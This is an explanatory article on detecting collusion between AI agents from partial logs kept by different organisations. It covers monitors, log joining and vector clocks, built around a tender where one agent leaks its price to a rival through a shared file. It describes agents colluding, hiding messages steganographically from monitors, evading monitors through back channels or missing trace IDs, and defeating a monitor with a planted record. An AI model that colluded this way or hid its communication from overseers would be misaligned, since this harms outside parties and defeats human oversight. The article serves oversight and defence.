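# Detecting Collusion Among AI Agents From Distributed, Partial Logs

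## What it means to detect collusion from logs

AI agents that work for different organisations increasingly meet in shared places such as marketplaces, document stores and message boards. They collude when they coordinate toward a goal that harms others or breaks the rules they act under, whether or not they exchange messages. Detecting collusion from logs means establishing from the various parties' records that such coordination took place. This is difficult because each party records only its own part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes how each organisation holds its own logs separately, with no link between them by default. Investigators faced this problem when they had to reconstruct the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing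 AI models, from the logs of several organisations.

### Agents, operators and their records

Reid and colleagues use "agent" to mean a large language model plus software that runs it in a loop. On each pass, the model plans a step, the software carries it out with some tool, and the result goes back to the model. An operator is any party that runs agents or tools and holds their logs. A developer can be an operator, and so can a company that stores files but runs no agents. An event is one recorded step, such as a message sent, a message received, a tool call or a decision. A log is the sequence of events that one operator recorded. A trace is the record of one run of the whole system, assembled from one or more logs.

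For example, suppose that agents B and C, run by different developers, are competing for a contract in a small sealed tender on marketplace M. Neither should learn the other's price before bidding closes. Both also have access to D, a document service. The times below are seconds after 10:00:00 on each party's own clock.

| Event | Whose log | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | B | 0.10 | B fixes its price |
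| b2 | B | 0.20 | B writes a file to D |
| d1 | D | 0.35 | D records the write |
| d2 | D | 0.60 | D serves the file to C |
| c1 | C | 0.50 | C receives the file |
| c2 | C | 0.70 | C sends its bid |
| m1 | M | 0.90 | M receives that bid |
| m2 | M | 1.00 | M closes the tender |

The table omits B's own bid to keep the example short. According to the timestamps, C received the file 0.10 seconds before D served it. This is impossible, so C's clock must be at least 0.10 seconds behind D's. Sorting the eight events by timestamp would therefore put them in the wrong order. One remedy is the vector clock, a list of counters that tracks which events could have influenced which others.

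If one company ran all four parties, assembling the trace would be fairly easy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the trace in that case as the union of the agents' traces ordered by time, with each internal message appearing twice, once as sent and once as received. A company that controls only some of the agents cannot see inside the agents on the other side of each exchange. Work on distributed monitoring often assumes away the harder parts of the problem. For example, *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) assumes that every location records its own sends and receives in the right order, that no records are missing, and that a session identifier shows which records belong together. An operator can meet these conditions in its own systems but cannot make its competitors meet them. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline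 Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2022) drops some of these assumptions and allows for missing events and entire unobserved subsystems. A partial log is one that lacks some events, fields or participants.

### Two rules for the tender

The independence rule forbids any chain of messages from one supplier's pricing to a rival's bid. The deadline rule requires every supplier to send its bid before M closes the tender.

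The events in the table break the independence rule. B fixes its price (b1) and then writes a file (b2). The write reaches D (d1), which later serves the file (d2). The file reaches C (c1), and C then sends its bid (c2). Each link in this chain is either two steps by the same party, in order, or a message that one party sent and another received.

No single log shows the whole chain from b1 to c2. B's log has a price and a file. D's log has a file coming in and going out again, which is normal for a document service. C's log has a download followed by a bid. M probably cares most about the rule, but its log is the least useful of the four, with one bid arriving and then the close. Connecting the pricing to the bid requires B's, D's and C's logs together.

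*Causal Past Logic*, a notation for such rules, can express the independence rule exactly. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026), each agent has its own sequence of events, called a lifeline, and the formula P_A(φ) holds at an event e if some event on A's lifeline that is causally visible from e satisfies φ. With *priced* standing for "fixes its price", the independence rule requires ¬P_B(*priced*) at every bid by C and ¬P_C(*priced*) at every bid by B. Event b1 is causally visible from c2 through D, so P_B(*priced*) is true at c2, and c2 violates the rule.

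The deadline rule is much easier to check here. M received the bid at 0.90 and closed at 1.00, both on its own clock. C must have sent the bid before M received it, so M's log is enough to show that C sent it before closing. Comparing c2 at 0.70 with m2 at 1.00 instead would be risky, because those readings come from two different clocks. If the bid had arrived after closing, M's log would not have been enough, because C might have sent it in time over a slow network.

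Human bidders have long been subject to something like the independence rule. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing, includes a *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985). In it, a bidder certifies that it set its prices without consulting, communicating or agreeing with a competitor for the purpose of restricting competition, and that it has not knowingly disclosed them. Bid rigging is illegal in every OECD member country and a crime in many, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025).

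However, whether a bidder has violated the certificate depends on purpose and content, while the independence rule considers only whether a path exists. B's file might be a public price list. The FAR's *Evaluating the certification* states that having published price lists does not in itself count as disclosure, but such a file would still break the independence rule. A violation of the rule therefore proves that information could have flowed from B's pricing to C's bid, but someone still has to check what the file contains.

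### Monitors and what their verdicts are worth

A monitor is a program that reads events and decides whether a stated rule holds. Its verdict can be satisfied, violated, or not yet decidable. The third verdict is needed because monitors often run while the system is still running. As *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) explains, a monitor can safely give one of the two final verdicts only if no later event could change it. Once C has bid using B's pricing, no later event can undo the violation of the independence rule. If C had never fetched the file, the verdict would have stayed open until bidding closed, because another bid could still have broken the rule.

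A sound monitor reports a violation only when there was one, and a complete monitor reports every violation the rule defines. It is hard to achieve both, but either is trivial alone. A monitor that never reports anything is sound, and one that always reports a violation is complete.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this by treating a rule P as the set of finite or infinite traces that obey it. A monitor is sound if it accepts only traces in P and rejects only traces outside P. It is violation-complete if it rejects every trace outside P, and satisfaction-complete if it accepts every trace in P. The paper proves that a sound monitor can have both kinds of completeness only if the rule is trivial, meaning that either every trace obeys it or none does. If the empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, obeys the rule, the monitor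 must accept it. Verdicts are irrevocable, so the monitor also accepts every continuation of the empty trace, which includes every trace. Since the monitor is sound, every trace must then obey the rule. If the empty trace breaks the rule, the same argument shows that no trace can obey it.

The usual approach is to give up on early confirmation and only detect violations, which is why "complete" above refers only to violations. It also helps to wait until the history is finished, as it is once a tender has closed. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) reports a detector with a machine-checked proof of both soundness and completeness, and attributes this to the detector reading a finished history and looking for patterns whose presence or absence that history determines.

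However, these guarantees apply only to the trace, which may record less than what happened. If D's log is removed from the example, a monitor that treats the remaining records as complete finds no chain and returns "satisfied", which is correct for the trace but not for the tender. The monitor's view, meaning the part or transformation of the events it can see, therefore matters a great deal. Even the weakest monitor considered in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) can read every channel between the agents, which is far more than anyone in the tender can see.

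### Four things called collusion

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. That works for a system with one designer, which the tender does not have. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) start from economics and law, where collusion generally means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. They also point out that the traditional marks of collusion fit AI badly, because it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm and existing law may not cover what it does. For work with logs, it seems best to require broken rules, as in the first definition, and harm to outsiders, as in the second, but not secrecy or intent, because logs seldom show whether either was present. This definition still covers four rather different kinds of conduct.

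**Open agreement.** B might propose in a file that both suppliers bid high, and C might write back to accept. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) applies a workable test for this, from Shi and colleagues, to pairs of agents assigned to check each other's work. A transcript counts as an agreement if one agent commits to approving the other's work and the other replies with the same commitment, or if one proposes a rule for both and the other explicitly accepts it. An unanswered proposal does not count, and neither do two unrelated commitments. Applying the test requires both sides of the conversation in the right order, and in the tender those sides could be in different logs.

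**Hidden messages.** Agents can communicate through steganography, hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. Motwani and colleagues called this secret collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses their term and adds that agents can in principle always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation. Reid and colleagues list word choice, choice of topic, bid amounts and timing as possible carriers. In the 2024 experiments, as Hammond and colleagues summarise them, GPT-4 got covert messages past an overseer 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Both models are several generations old, so the figures show that covert messaging is possible but are weak evidence of how often current agents could do it.

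Nor does it take an agent that wants to deceive. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective J into a main goal g, such as profit, and a term h for the conditions on reaching it. Collusion raises g whether or not anyone notices, and only collusion that somebody catches lowers h. Secret collusion therefore scores higher on J = g + h than either honest play or open collusion, and optimisation toward J can produce it without any plan to mislead. (They also rank honest play above open collusion. That does not follow from their two conditions unless the penalty is larger than the gain.)

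The independence rule can still work when agents hide information in their messages, because it ignores content. A price concealed in the wording of a recipe still travels from B to D to C, and the monitor can find that chain if the logs recorded the transfer. A covert channel, which is a means of passing information that the monitor does not recognise as communication, defeats the rule.

Sellers can coordinate without exchanging messages when each watches the others' prices and learns that undercutting is unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where margins in places with two or three competing stations rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. (Hammond and colleagues, relying on an earlier version of the same research, give 28% for markets with two.) *Faithful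 yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5 held prices above the Nash level, the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent's written reasoning could reveal such behaviour. The GPT-5 result is discouraging on that point, because the structure of the model's stated reasoning matched the structure of its pricing while prices stayed high. Evidently, an agent can give an accurate account of how it sets prices even when those prices are not competitive.

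High prices are not enough to establish collusion either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion is defined by strategies rather than outcomes. Two agents that both charge a high price form a cartel only if one would respond to the other's undercutting with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Prices alone cannot show whether an agent would respond this way.

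**Harm divided into harmless steps.** *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an orchestrating agent that splits a harmful task among different sub-agents, so that the harm is visible only when their traces are combined. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Whether the orchestrated case counts as collusion is debatable, because the sub-agents may not know about the larger task. If collusion requires coordination toward a harmful goal, but not that every participant knows the goal, then the orchestrated case qualifies and an accidental accumulation of reasonable actions does not. The two may look the same to someone who has only one log.

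### Rules on one run and dependence across many

A single run is enough to break the independence rule. The eight events contain a forbidden chain, so they break the rule regardless of what happens in other tenders. Tacit collusion generally gives an investigator no such violation to identify in a single run. Two suppliers who both bid 940 may have colluded, or they may have had the same costs.

Computer scientists distinguish trace properties, which each run meets or fails by itself, from hyperproperties (Clarkson and Schneider's 2008 term), which are requirements on a set of runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives information flow as an example, since checking it requires comparing several executions. Whether an agent would punish undercutting is a similar question, because it depends on how the agent behaves when a rival does undercut, and the run being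 examined may not include that. *HyperPCTL* (2018) extends the idea to requirements about probabilities, which roughly covers statistical dependence between bidders.

A toy calculation shows why the number of tenders matters. Suppose B and C each choose a high or a low price, with equal odds and independently of each other. They match in half of all tenders on average, so one match is only weak evidence against independence. The chance that they match in twenty tenders in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so twenty straight matches would make independence hard to believe. Independence means that P(b, c) = P(b) · P(c) for every pair of prices b and c, and estimating these probabilities takes many tenders.

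Even a firm finding of dependence does not establish collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Both suppliers may read the same commodity index or run on the same language model. The better condition is P(b, c | z) = P(b | z) · P(c | z), where z stands for everything the two could legitimately have in common, but an investigator seldom knows all of z. C could also break the independence rule in every tender without producing any correlation, by downloading B's file each time but never letting it affect a bid.

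## What each party records and how records are joined

The four logs in the tender together contain a forbidden chain, but an investigator can see it only after working out that b2 in B's log and d1 in D's log describe the same write. Joining logs means making many such identifications. The investigator has to map the logs to one schema, decide which identities belong to the same agent, match each send to its receive, and link events that touch the same file. All of these steps depend on what each party recorded.

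### What each party has

An agent often depends on two companies, a developer that serves the model and a deployer that runs the software around it. The table shows the records that these two and three other kinds of party typically hold, though practice varies a good deal.

| Party | Usually records | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, reasoning text, replies and requested tool calls, with times and the customer's account | What the tool did; which of the customer's agents made the request |
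| Agent deployer | Instructions, messages, tool arguments and results, memory reads and writes, its own names for its agents | Reasoning text that the developer withholds; anything inside other companies' agents |
| Tool server, such as D | Arguments it received, results it returned, credentials, changes to its files | The prompt and reasoning behind a call; what the agent did with the result |
| Platform, such as M | Accounts, bids, and messages that pass through it | Contacts made elsewhere; which model is behind an account |
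| Network provider | Addresses, times and sizes of connections | Content, which encryption hides; which agent is behind an address |

When C fetches the file, the developer of C's model may have a record of the reasoning that led to the request. C's deployer has the request and the file. D has the file's history, which includes the account that wrote it and is the only record connecting the file to B.

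Users may also have relevant information, such as details of the accounts and permissions they gave an agent (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

### Mapping the logs to one schema

B's deployer might log the write as a memory operation while D logs it as an upload. A common schema gives both records the same fields, such as actor, action, object and time. The main candidate for this schema is a set of conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start, end and named attributes.

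OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, that repository had no official release and the conventions were marked "Development".

A join can fail simply because operators use different versions of the OpenTelemetry conventions. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in an edition from before the move, software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old conventions by default. Two operators can therefore follow the rules but record the same information under different field names.

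That edition also requires few fields. Every span for running an agent must name the operation and the model provider, but identifiers for the agent and the conversation are required only where they apply or are available. Prompts, replies and system instructions are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive data, and the recording software may let users truncate messages. An investigator with two logs in this format can expect to learn that an agent ran and who supplied its model, but not necessarily what it read or wrote.

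### Resolving identities across operators

An agent's name may be unique within a company but not across companies. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, asks customers to give each agent in a multi-agent workflow its own name, but two suppliers could still both call theirs "bidder". Putting the operator's name in front distinguishes the two agents, as in B/bidder and C/bidder.

Connecting an agent to its accounts is harder. D's log contains an account or an API key (a secret string that identifies a customer's software), not the name C's deployer uses for C. The investigator needs a list of which agent held which credential and when, and usually only the deployer can supply it.

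The names that agents report to the tools they use are a weak substitute. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose software development kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The 2026-07-28 version of MCP, summarised in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), recommends that clients identify themselves on each request but does not require it. A glossary by Zuplo, an API company, adds that these names are self-reported and unverified, and should not be used for security decisions.

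Identities also change over time. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that operators can copy, modify or restart an agent with almost no effort. After "Model A" receives a penalty, its developer might deploy a barely different "Model A.1" with a clean reputation. When records are joined, each identity should therefore include a version and the period in which that version ran. Otherwise the bids of several successive agents could look like one bidder's history.

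### Matching each send to its receive

Matching Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages requires the request ID, the client, the server and the approximate time. A response repeats the ID of its request, but the client chooses that ID, and another client can choose the same one. IDs can be as simple as 2, which is the request ID in the MCP project's example.

The July 2026 version also removed protocol-level sessions, along with the header that identified them. To connect several calls, a server now issues its own handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. An investigator can group calls by this handle but first has to find out which argument contains it.

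Some records have no matching record in another log. The 2026 Model Context Protocol specification forbids notifications, which are one-way messages, from carrying an ID, and the receiver must not reply. If a response stream breaks, the client must reissue the request under a new ID, so the logs may show two writes where B intended one. Results of file reads now come with a caching period, and a server can allow shared intermediaries to cache them. C could then receive B's file from a cache without D recording the read. An unmatched receive is therefore not evidence of tampering by itself.

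Agents that message each other directly may use a different protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A). Its 2025 versions gave each message an ID and let it also carry IDs for a task and a wider context. These IDs help join records of direct conversations, but B and C communicate only through a file.

Trace identifiers deal with most of these problems if everyone uses them. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a value called `traceparent`, which a caller attaches to its request. In the MCP project's example it reads:

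`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the format's version. The next 32 identify the whole trace, and the 16 after that identify the caller's span. The last two hold flags, which here indicate that the caller may have recorded the span. The receiver keeps the trace ID, creates a span ID for its own work and records the caller's span as its parent. The parent ID links the received message to one send without comparing clocks.

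The Model Context Protocol project has documented a convention for including the trace identifier field `traceparent` and two companion fields for extra data in a request's metadata. A valid request can omit these fields.

### Joining the tender twice

Normally B's write and C's fetch would belong to separate traces, because C doesn't receive B's trace ID when it fetches the stored file. For the first join, suppose M gives the tender a trace ID, T, and every party attaches T to all its requests about the tender. B's write is span 1, C's fetch is span 2, and C's bid is span 3.

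For the second join, suppose that nobody uses trace identifiers, but the logs contain the file's name, `quote.txt`, and a content hash, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a good hash function, different files practically never do.

| Link | With a shared trace identifier | With file name and content hash |
|---|---|---|
| b2 → d1 | D's entry has trace T and parent span 1 | B and D both log `quote.txt` with hash 9f3c |
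| d1 → d2 | Both entries have trace T and the same file | Both entries have the same name and hash |
| d2 → c1 | D's entry has trace T and parent span 2, which is C's fetch | C logs a download of `quote.txt` with hash 9f3c |
| c2 → m1 | M's entry has trace T and parent span 3 | The file is no help here, so the match uses C's account and the bid amount |

The two remaining links, b1 → b2 and c1 → c2, each lie within a single log. Both joins produce the full chain from B's pricing to C's bid and so expose the violation.

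The d1 → d2 row is needed even though D's log already puts d1 first, because a document service has many customers, and its order of events alone would connect every write to every later download by anyone. Almost any supplier that used D would then appear to break the independence rule. To avoid this, the investigator can treat each file as a separate participant with its own sequence of events, so that a write leads only to later reads of the same file. This method misses some real flows. For example, if D summarized B's file and C read the summary, the chain would be broken unless D had recorded the summary's source.

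The first join is more precise, but it needs an agreement in advance, and colluding suppliers have good reason to leave T off their requests. The second needs no shared identifier, but every party must hash exactly the same bytes. The hashes can easily differ, for example if C's deployer keeps only a truncated copy or D converts the file to plain text before serving it.

### Wrong matches

Suppose M had also put a blank form for suppliers on D, named `quote.txt`, and C downloaded the form but never accessed B's file. Joining records by file name alone would link B's write to C's download and report a violation that never happened. Comparing hashes removes this false match.

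Matching hashes can also mislead, because they show only that two parties had the same content. If B and C each hold an unaltered copy of M's form, their hashes match although neither supplier got the form from the other. To show how the form travelled, the investigator still needs D's records of the write and the download.

A shared credential causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose a software company runs C for one supplier and another agent, F, for an unrelated customer, and both agents use the company's single API key at D. F downloads B's file, and C never sees it. D's log shows only that the key fetched the file, so an investigator who has assigned the key to C will see what looks like a complete chain from B's pricing to C's bid. The file's name and hash are correct, so nothing in D's log reveals the mistake. The software company's log can correct it if it records which agent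 made each call.

A sound monitor does not protect against records that were joined incorrectly, because its guarantee covers only the trace it reads. I expect most disputes over a reported violation to be about how records were joined, so it seems wise to store the evidence for each link with the link itself. A reviewer can then see whether the link depends on a parent span, a hash, a credential or just a name.

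### What a monitor can do with the fields it gets

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much a monitor can do with existing traces, without running any agents. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks, each a chain of mostly harmless-looking tool calls. They converted the calls into typed events and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about data and time.

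The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or making a payment. The rule for deletion is □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some point up to now". The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) in AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, and 347 of 483 (71.8%) on STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), far too many for a system that blocks actions automatically.

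However, the temporal logic contributed almost nothing. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contained an explicit approval, so the monitor flagged every risky action it recognised. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Neither benchmark recorded timestamps, so the monitor could not check any rule with a time limit.

To see what each field contributes, they repeated the test on AgentDojo's banking tasks with progressively richer traces, using only the payment rule.

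| What the trace contains | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flags that one planted line removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action only | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the payment's recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also a trustworthy source for the recipient's details | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approval identifiers | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
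| Also times and states | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |

Once the trace included recipients, the monitor could limit its alarms to payments whose recipient did not appear in earlier account data, written as transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p). The false alarm rate fell from 44% to 24%, but this estimate is imprecise because the test had only 25 harmless banking runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

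The last column comes from an attack on the monitor. The researchers planted one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a known payee. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the recipient's details came in the response to a lookup the agent had made. This check is the same operation as matching a receive to its send, and it stopped the attack completely. On untampered traces the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so an evaluation without an attacker would have missed the difference. An attacker who can also forge the lookup, or take over the tool that answers it, could still defeat the stronger version.

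The results also depended on the schema mapping, which assigns tool names to action types. An early version matched the approval keyword "ack" inside the names of unrelated Slack tools. Across four alternative mappings, the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

These benchmarks test attacks on agents rather than collusion between them, so the percentages are weak evidence about the tender. Detecting collusion should also depend on which fields are recorded, because a monitor for collusion likewise has to connect an action to earlier events.

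Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, the trust domain, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the source and the recipient, IDs for the session and the approval, and the state before and after the event. They add that defining these fields is not enough if the interaction produces nothing to record in them. In AgentDojo, for example, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything afterward. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask for confirmation, users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

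The twelve fields would suit one operator's trace better than a trace joined across operators, for which an investigator would also want a span or message ID and a content hash. MCP has dropped sessions, so the session ID would have to come from elsewhere.

### What to log and how long to keep it

To detect collusion, Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms log three kinds of activity by default: communication between agents, including prompts, responses, timestamps and routing decisions; actions such as bids, prices and API calls; and reads and writes to shared or persistent memory. The memory records matter most in the tender, because B's file works as memory that both suppliers can access and a log of direct messages between B and C would be empty.

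Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. The metadata should include timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location, and identifiers for the model or component. For each tool call, they want a record of what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent gained access. A good record of how the agent gained access could resolve the shared-credential case above.

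The anonymised identifiers may make records harder to join. If each operator replaces names with its own random codes, nobody can tell that two codes refer to the same party unless the operators keep a way to translate them. But the privacy concern behind the recommendation is real, since full logs can contain personal data and business secrets.

Retention periods are a bigger obstacle when evidence builds up slowly. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period similar to Anthropic's 30 days, with extensions for investigations and for riskier settings such as financial decisions. Thirty days may be enough to investigate a single tender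 if someone complains promptly. But a run of twenty matching bids in monthly tenders takes more than a year and a half to appear, and by then the logs from the early tenders would have been deleted.

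## Ordering events recorded by different clocks

Sorting the four joined logs by timestamp can put events in the wrong order. In the tender, it gives b1, b2, d1, c1, d2, c2, m1, m2, with C's download (c1) before D's serving of the file (d2). A monitor reading events in this order finds a download with no earlier send. If it discards the download as an error, it also loses the link between B's pricing and C's bid, and so misses the violation.

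The impossible pair shows that C's clock is at least 0.10 seconds behind D's. A message from C to D would give an upper limit on the skew. Suppose the logs also showed C requesting the file at 0.35 and D receiving the request at 0.55. D's clock could then be at most 0.20 seconds ahead of C's, so the skew would be between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds.

Adding 0.15 seconds to all of C's timestamps and sorting again would put these eight events in the right order, but the same correction may not work for other events, because skew changes over time and computers adjust their clocks while they run. Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues point out in *Logical Physical Clocks* that leap seconds and such adjustments can make timestamps go backwards. Sorting by time can then put even a single operator's events in the wrong order, so it helps if each operator also numbers its events.

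### Happens-before

Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined an order that needs no clocks. His happens-before relation, written →, is the smallest relation that satisfies three conditions:

1. If a and b are events of the same participant and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
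3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

This is the causal order. For Lamport, a → b means that a could have affected b, and two events are concurrent if neither could have affected the other. In the tender, the first condition gives b1 → b2, d1 → d2 and c1 → c2, the second gives b2 → d1 and d2 → c1, and the third combines these into b1 → c2, all without using the timestamps.

All eight events in the tender lie on one chain, so no two of them are concurrent. If a third supplier, E, sets its price and bids without ever using D, its pricing is concurrent with both b1 and c2, even though b1 → c2. Schwarz and Mattern note in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* that concurrency is not transitive. An investigator therefore cannot rule out dealings between B and C by showing that neither had contact with E.

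### Vector clocks

It is easy to trace a path through eight events by eye, but not through eight million. Vector clocks turn the search into a comparison of numbers. Each participant keeps a list of counters, one for every participant, all starting at zero. The rules, as Schwarz and Mattern give them, are:

- **Increment.** At every event, a participant adds one to its own counter.
- **Attach.** When it sends a message, it attaches the updated list.
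- **Take the maximum.** When it receives a message, it adds one to its own counter and then, for each position, keeps the larger of its own number and the attached one.
- **Compare.** Event e precedes event f exactly when no counter of e exceeds the matching counter of f and at least one is smaller.

The table applies these rules to the tender, with counters in the order B, D, C. As in the join, `quote.txt` counts as a separate participant, so D's counter covers only events on that file. The table omits M's counter, which would add nothing because M only receives the bid at the end.

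| Event | What happens to the counters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | B adds one | (1,0,0) |
| b2 | B adds one and attaches the list to the file | (2,0,0) |
| d1 | D adds one and takes the maximum with (2,0,0) | (2,1,0) |
| d2 | D adds one and attaches the list to the file it serves | (2,2,0) |
| c1 | C adds one and takes the maximum with (2,2,0) | (2,2,1) |
| c2 | C adds one | (2,2,2) |

All three counters in (1,0,0) are smaller than their counterparts in (2,2,2), so b1 precedes c2. c2's counters also show that its causal past, including c2 itself, contains two events each from B, D and C. Checking whether an event precedes another participant's event therefore takes only one comparison. Since b1 is B's first event and c2 has a 2 in B's position, b1 must be in c2's past.

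Lamport's original clock used a single number instead of a list. Each event gets one more than the largest number among its direct predecessors, so the six events above are numbered 1 to 6. A cause always has a smaller number than its effect, but an event with a smaller number isn't necessarily a cause. For example, b1 has the number 1 and E's bid would get 2, although nothing connects them. A single number therefore cannot show that two events are unrelated, but vector clocks can, because comparing two events' lists shows whether either event could have affected the other.

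### When D does not pass the counters on

C fetches the file some time after B writes it, so D has to store B's counters with the file and send both to C. If D doesn't, C starts from its own zeros, so c1 becomes (0,0,1) and c2 becomes (0,0,2). Then b1 (1,0,0) and c2 each have one counter larger than the other's, so they look concurrent and the independence rule seems to hold. The problem can't be detected from C's counters, because an honest supplier's would look the same after two steps of its own.

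*Token Coherence* (2026), a scheme for keeping agents' copies of shared material up to date, makes vector clocks optional and leaves them out by default, because version numbers are enough to keep a single document consistent. According to the paper, however, dependencies across several documents may need full vector clocks. Colluding agents could create such a dependency by copying a price from one file into another.

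An investigator who has D's log can repair the gap afterwards. Schwarz and Mattern describe an algorithm that starts from an event and works backwards. From each event it goes to the previous event in the same log and, if the event is a receive, also to the matching send. It counts the events it visits for each participant. From c2 it reaches c1, d2, d1, b2 and b1. Counting c2 itself, that makes two events each for B, D and C, which restores (2,2,2). The work for one event grows in proportion to the number of events in its past. Attached counters therefore add little to an investigation after the tender has closed, provided every log is available and the investigator has matched sends to receives correctly.

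Vector clocks are more valuable when a verdict is needed while the agents are still running. The monitors in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* work this way, and they attach vector clocks to every message. Vector clocks also help if D refuses to hand over its log. The timestamp (2,2,2) in C's log would still show that C's bid came after B's second event, and B's log would show that B had fixed its price by then.

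The list can get long, because it needs an entry for every participant and, here, for every file as well. Kulkarni and colleagues consider that prohibitive in large systems. Schwarz and Mattern describe a scheme by Fowler and Zwaenepoel that keeps messages smaller by having a sender attach only its own counter. C's bid would then have the list (0,2,2), whose middle number points to D's second event. D's entry for that event is (2,2,0), which points to B. The investigator therefore needs D's log again to trace the bid back to B.

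No version of the algorithm can detect a message that nobody recorded. Lamport gives the example of someone who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may put the friend's request first, because the phone call took place outside it. Kulkarni and colleagues call the assumption that there are no such back channels obsolete for today's loosely connected systems. The assumption is even less safe when parties collude, because they have a motive to use a back channel. If B's developer emails the price to C's developer, b1 and c2 are still concurrent, because "concurrent" means only that the four logs contain no path between them.

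### Clocks with bounded skew

Timestamps are useful because they do not depend on which channel the parties used. Analysts usually assume partial synchrony, meaning that clock skew never exceeds a known bound ε. If two timestamps are more than ε apart, the event with the earlier timestamp happened first.

To see why, suppose that ε is 0.15 seconds and compare b1, at 0.10 on B's clock, with c2, at 0.70 on C's. If c2 had happened first, B's clock would have read 0.10 or less when C's read 0.70. The skew would have been at least 0.60 seconds, which the assumption rules out. The argument also requires that B's clock never runs backwards.

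Timestamps that are closer together don't establish the order of events. D logged serving the file at 0.60 and C logged receiving it at 0.50, which is too small a difference to show which came first. The matched message shows that D served the file before C received it. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) treats events whose timestamps differ by less than ε as possibly simultaneous. If no message links two such events, a checker has to consider both orders.

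A claimed bound ε needs evidence beyond matched messages, which can show that it is too small but cannot confirm it. The file transfer proves a skew of at least 0.10 seconds, so an operator who promised an ε of 0.05 seconds was wrong. Even if every message had been consistent with 0.05 seconds, the clocks could still have differed by more.

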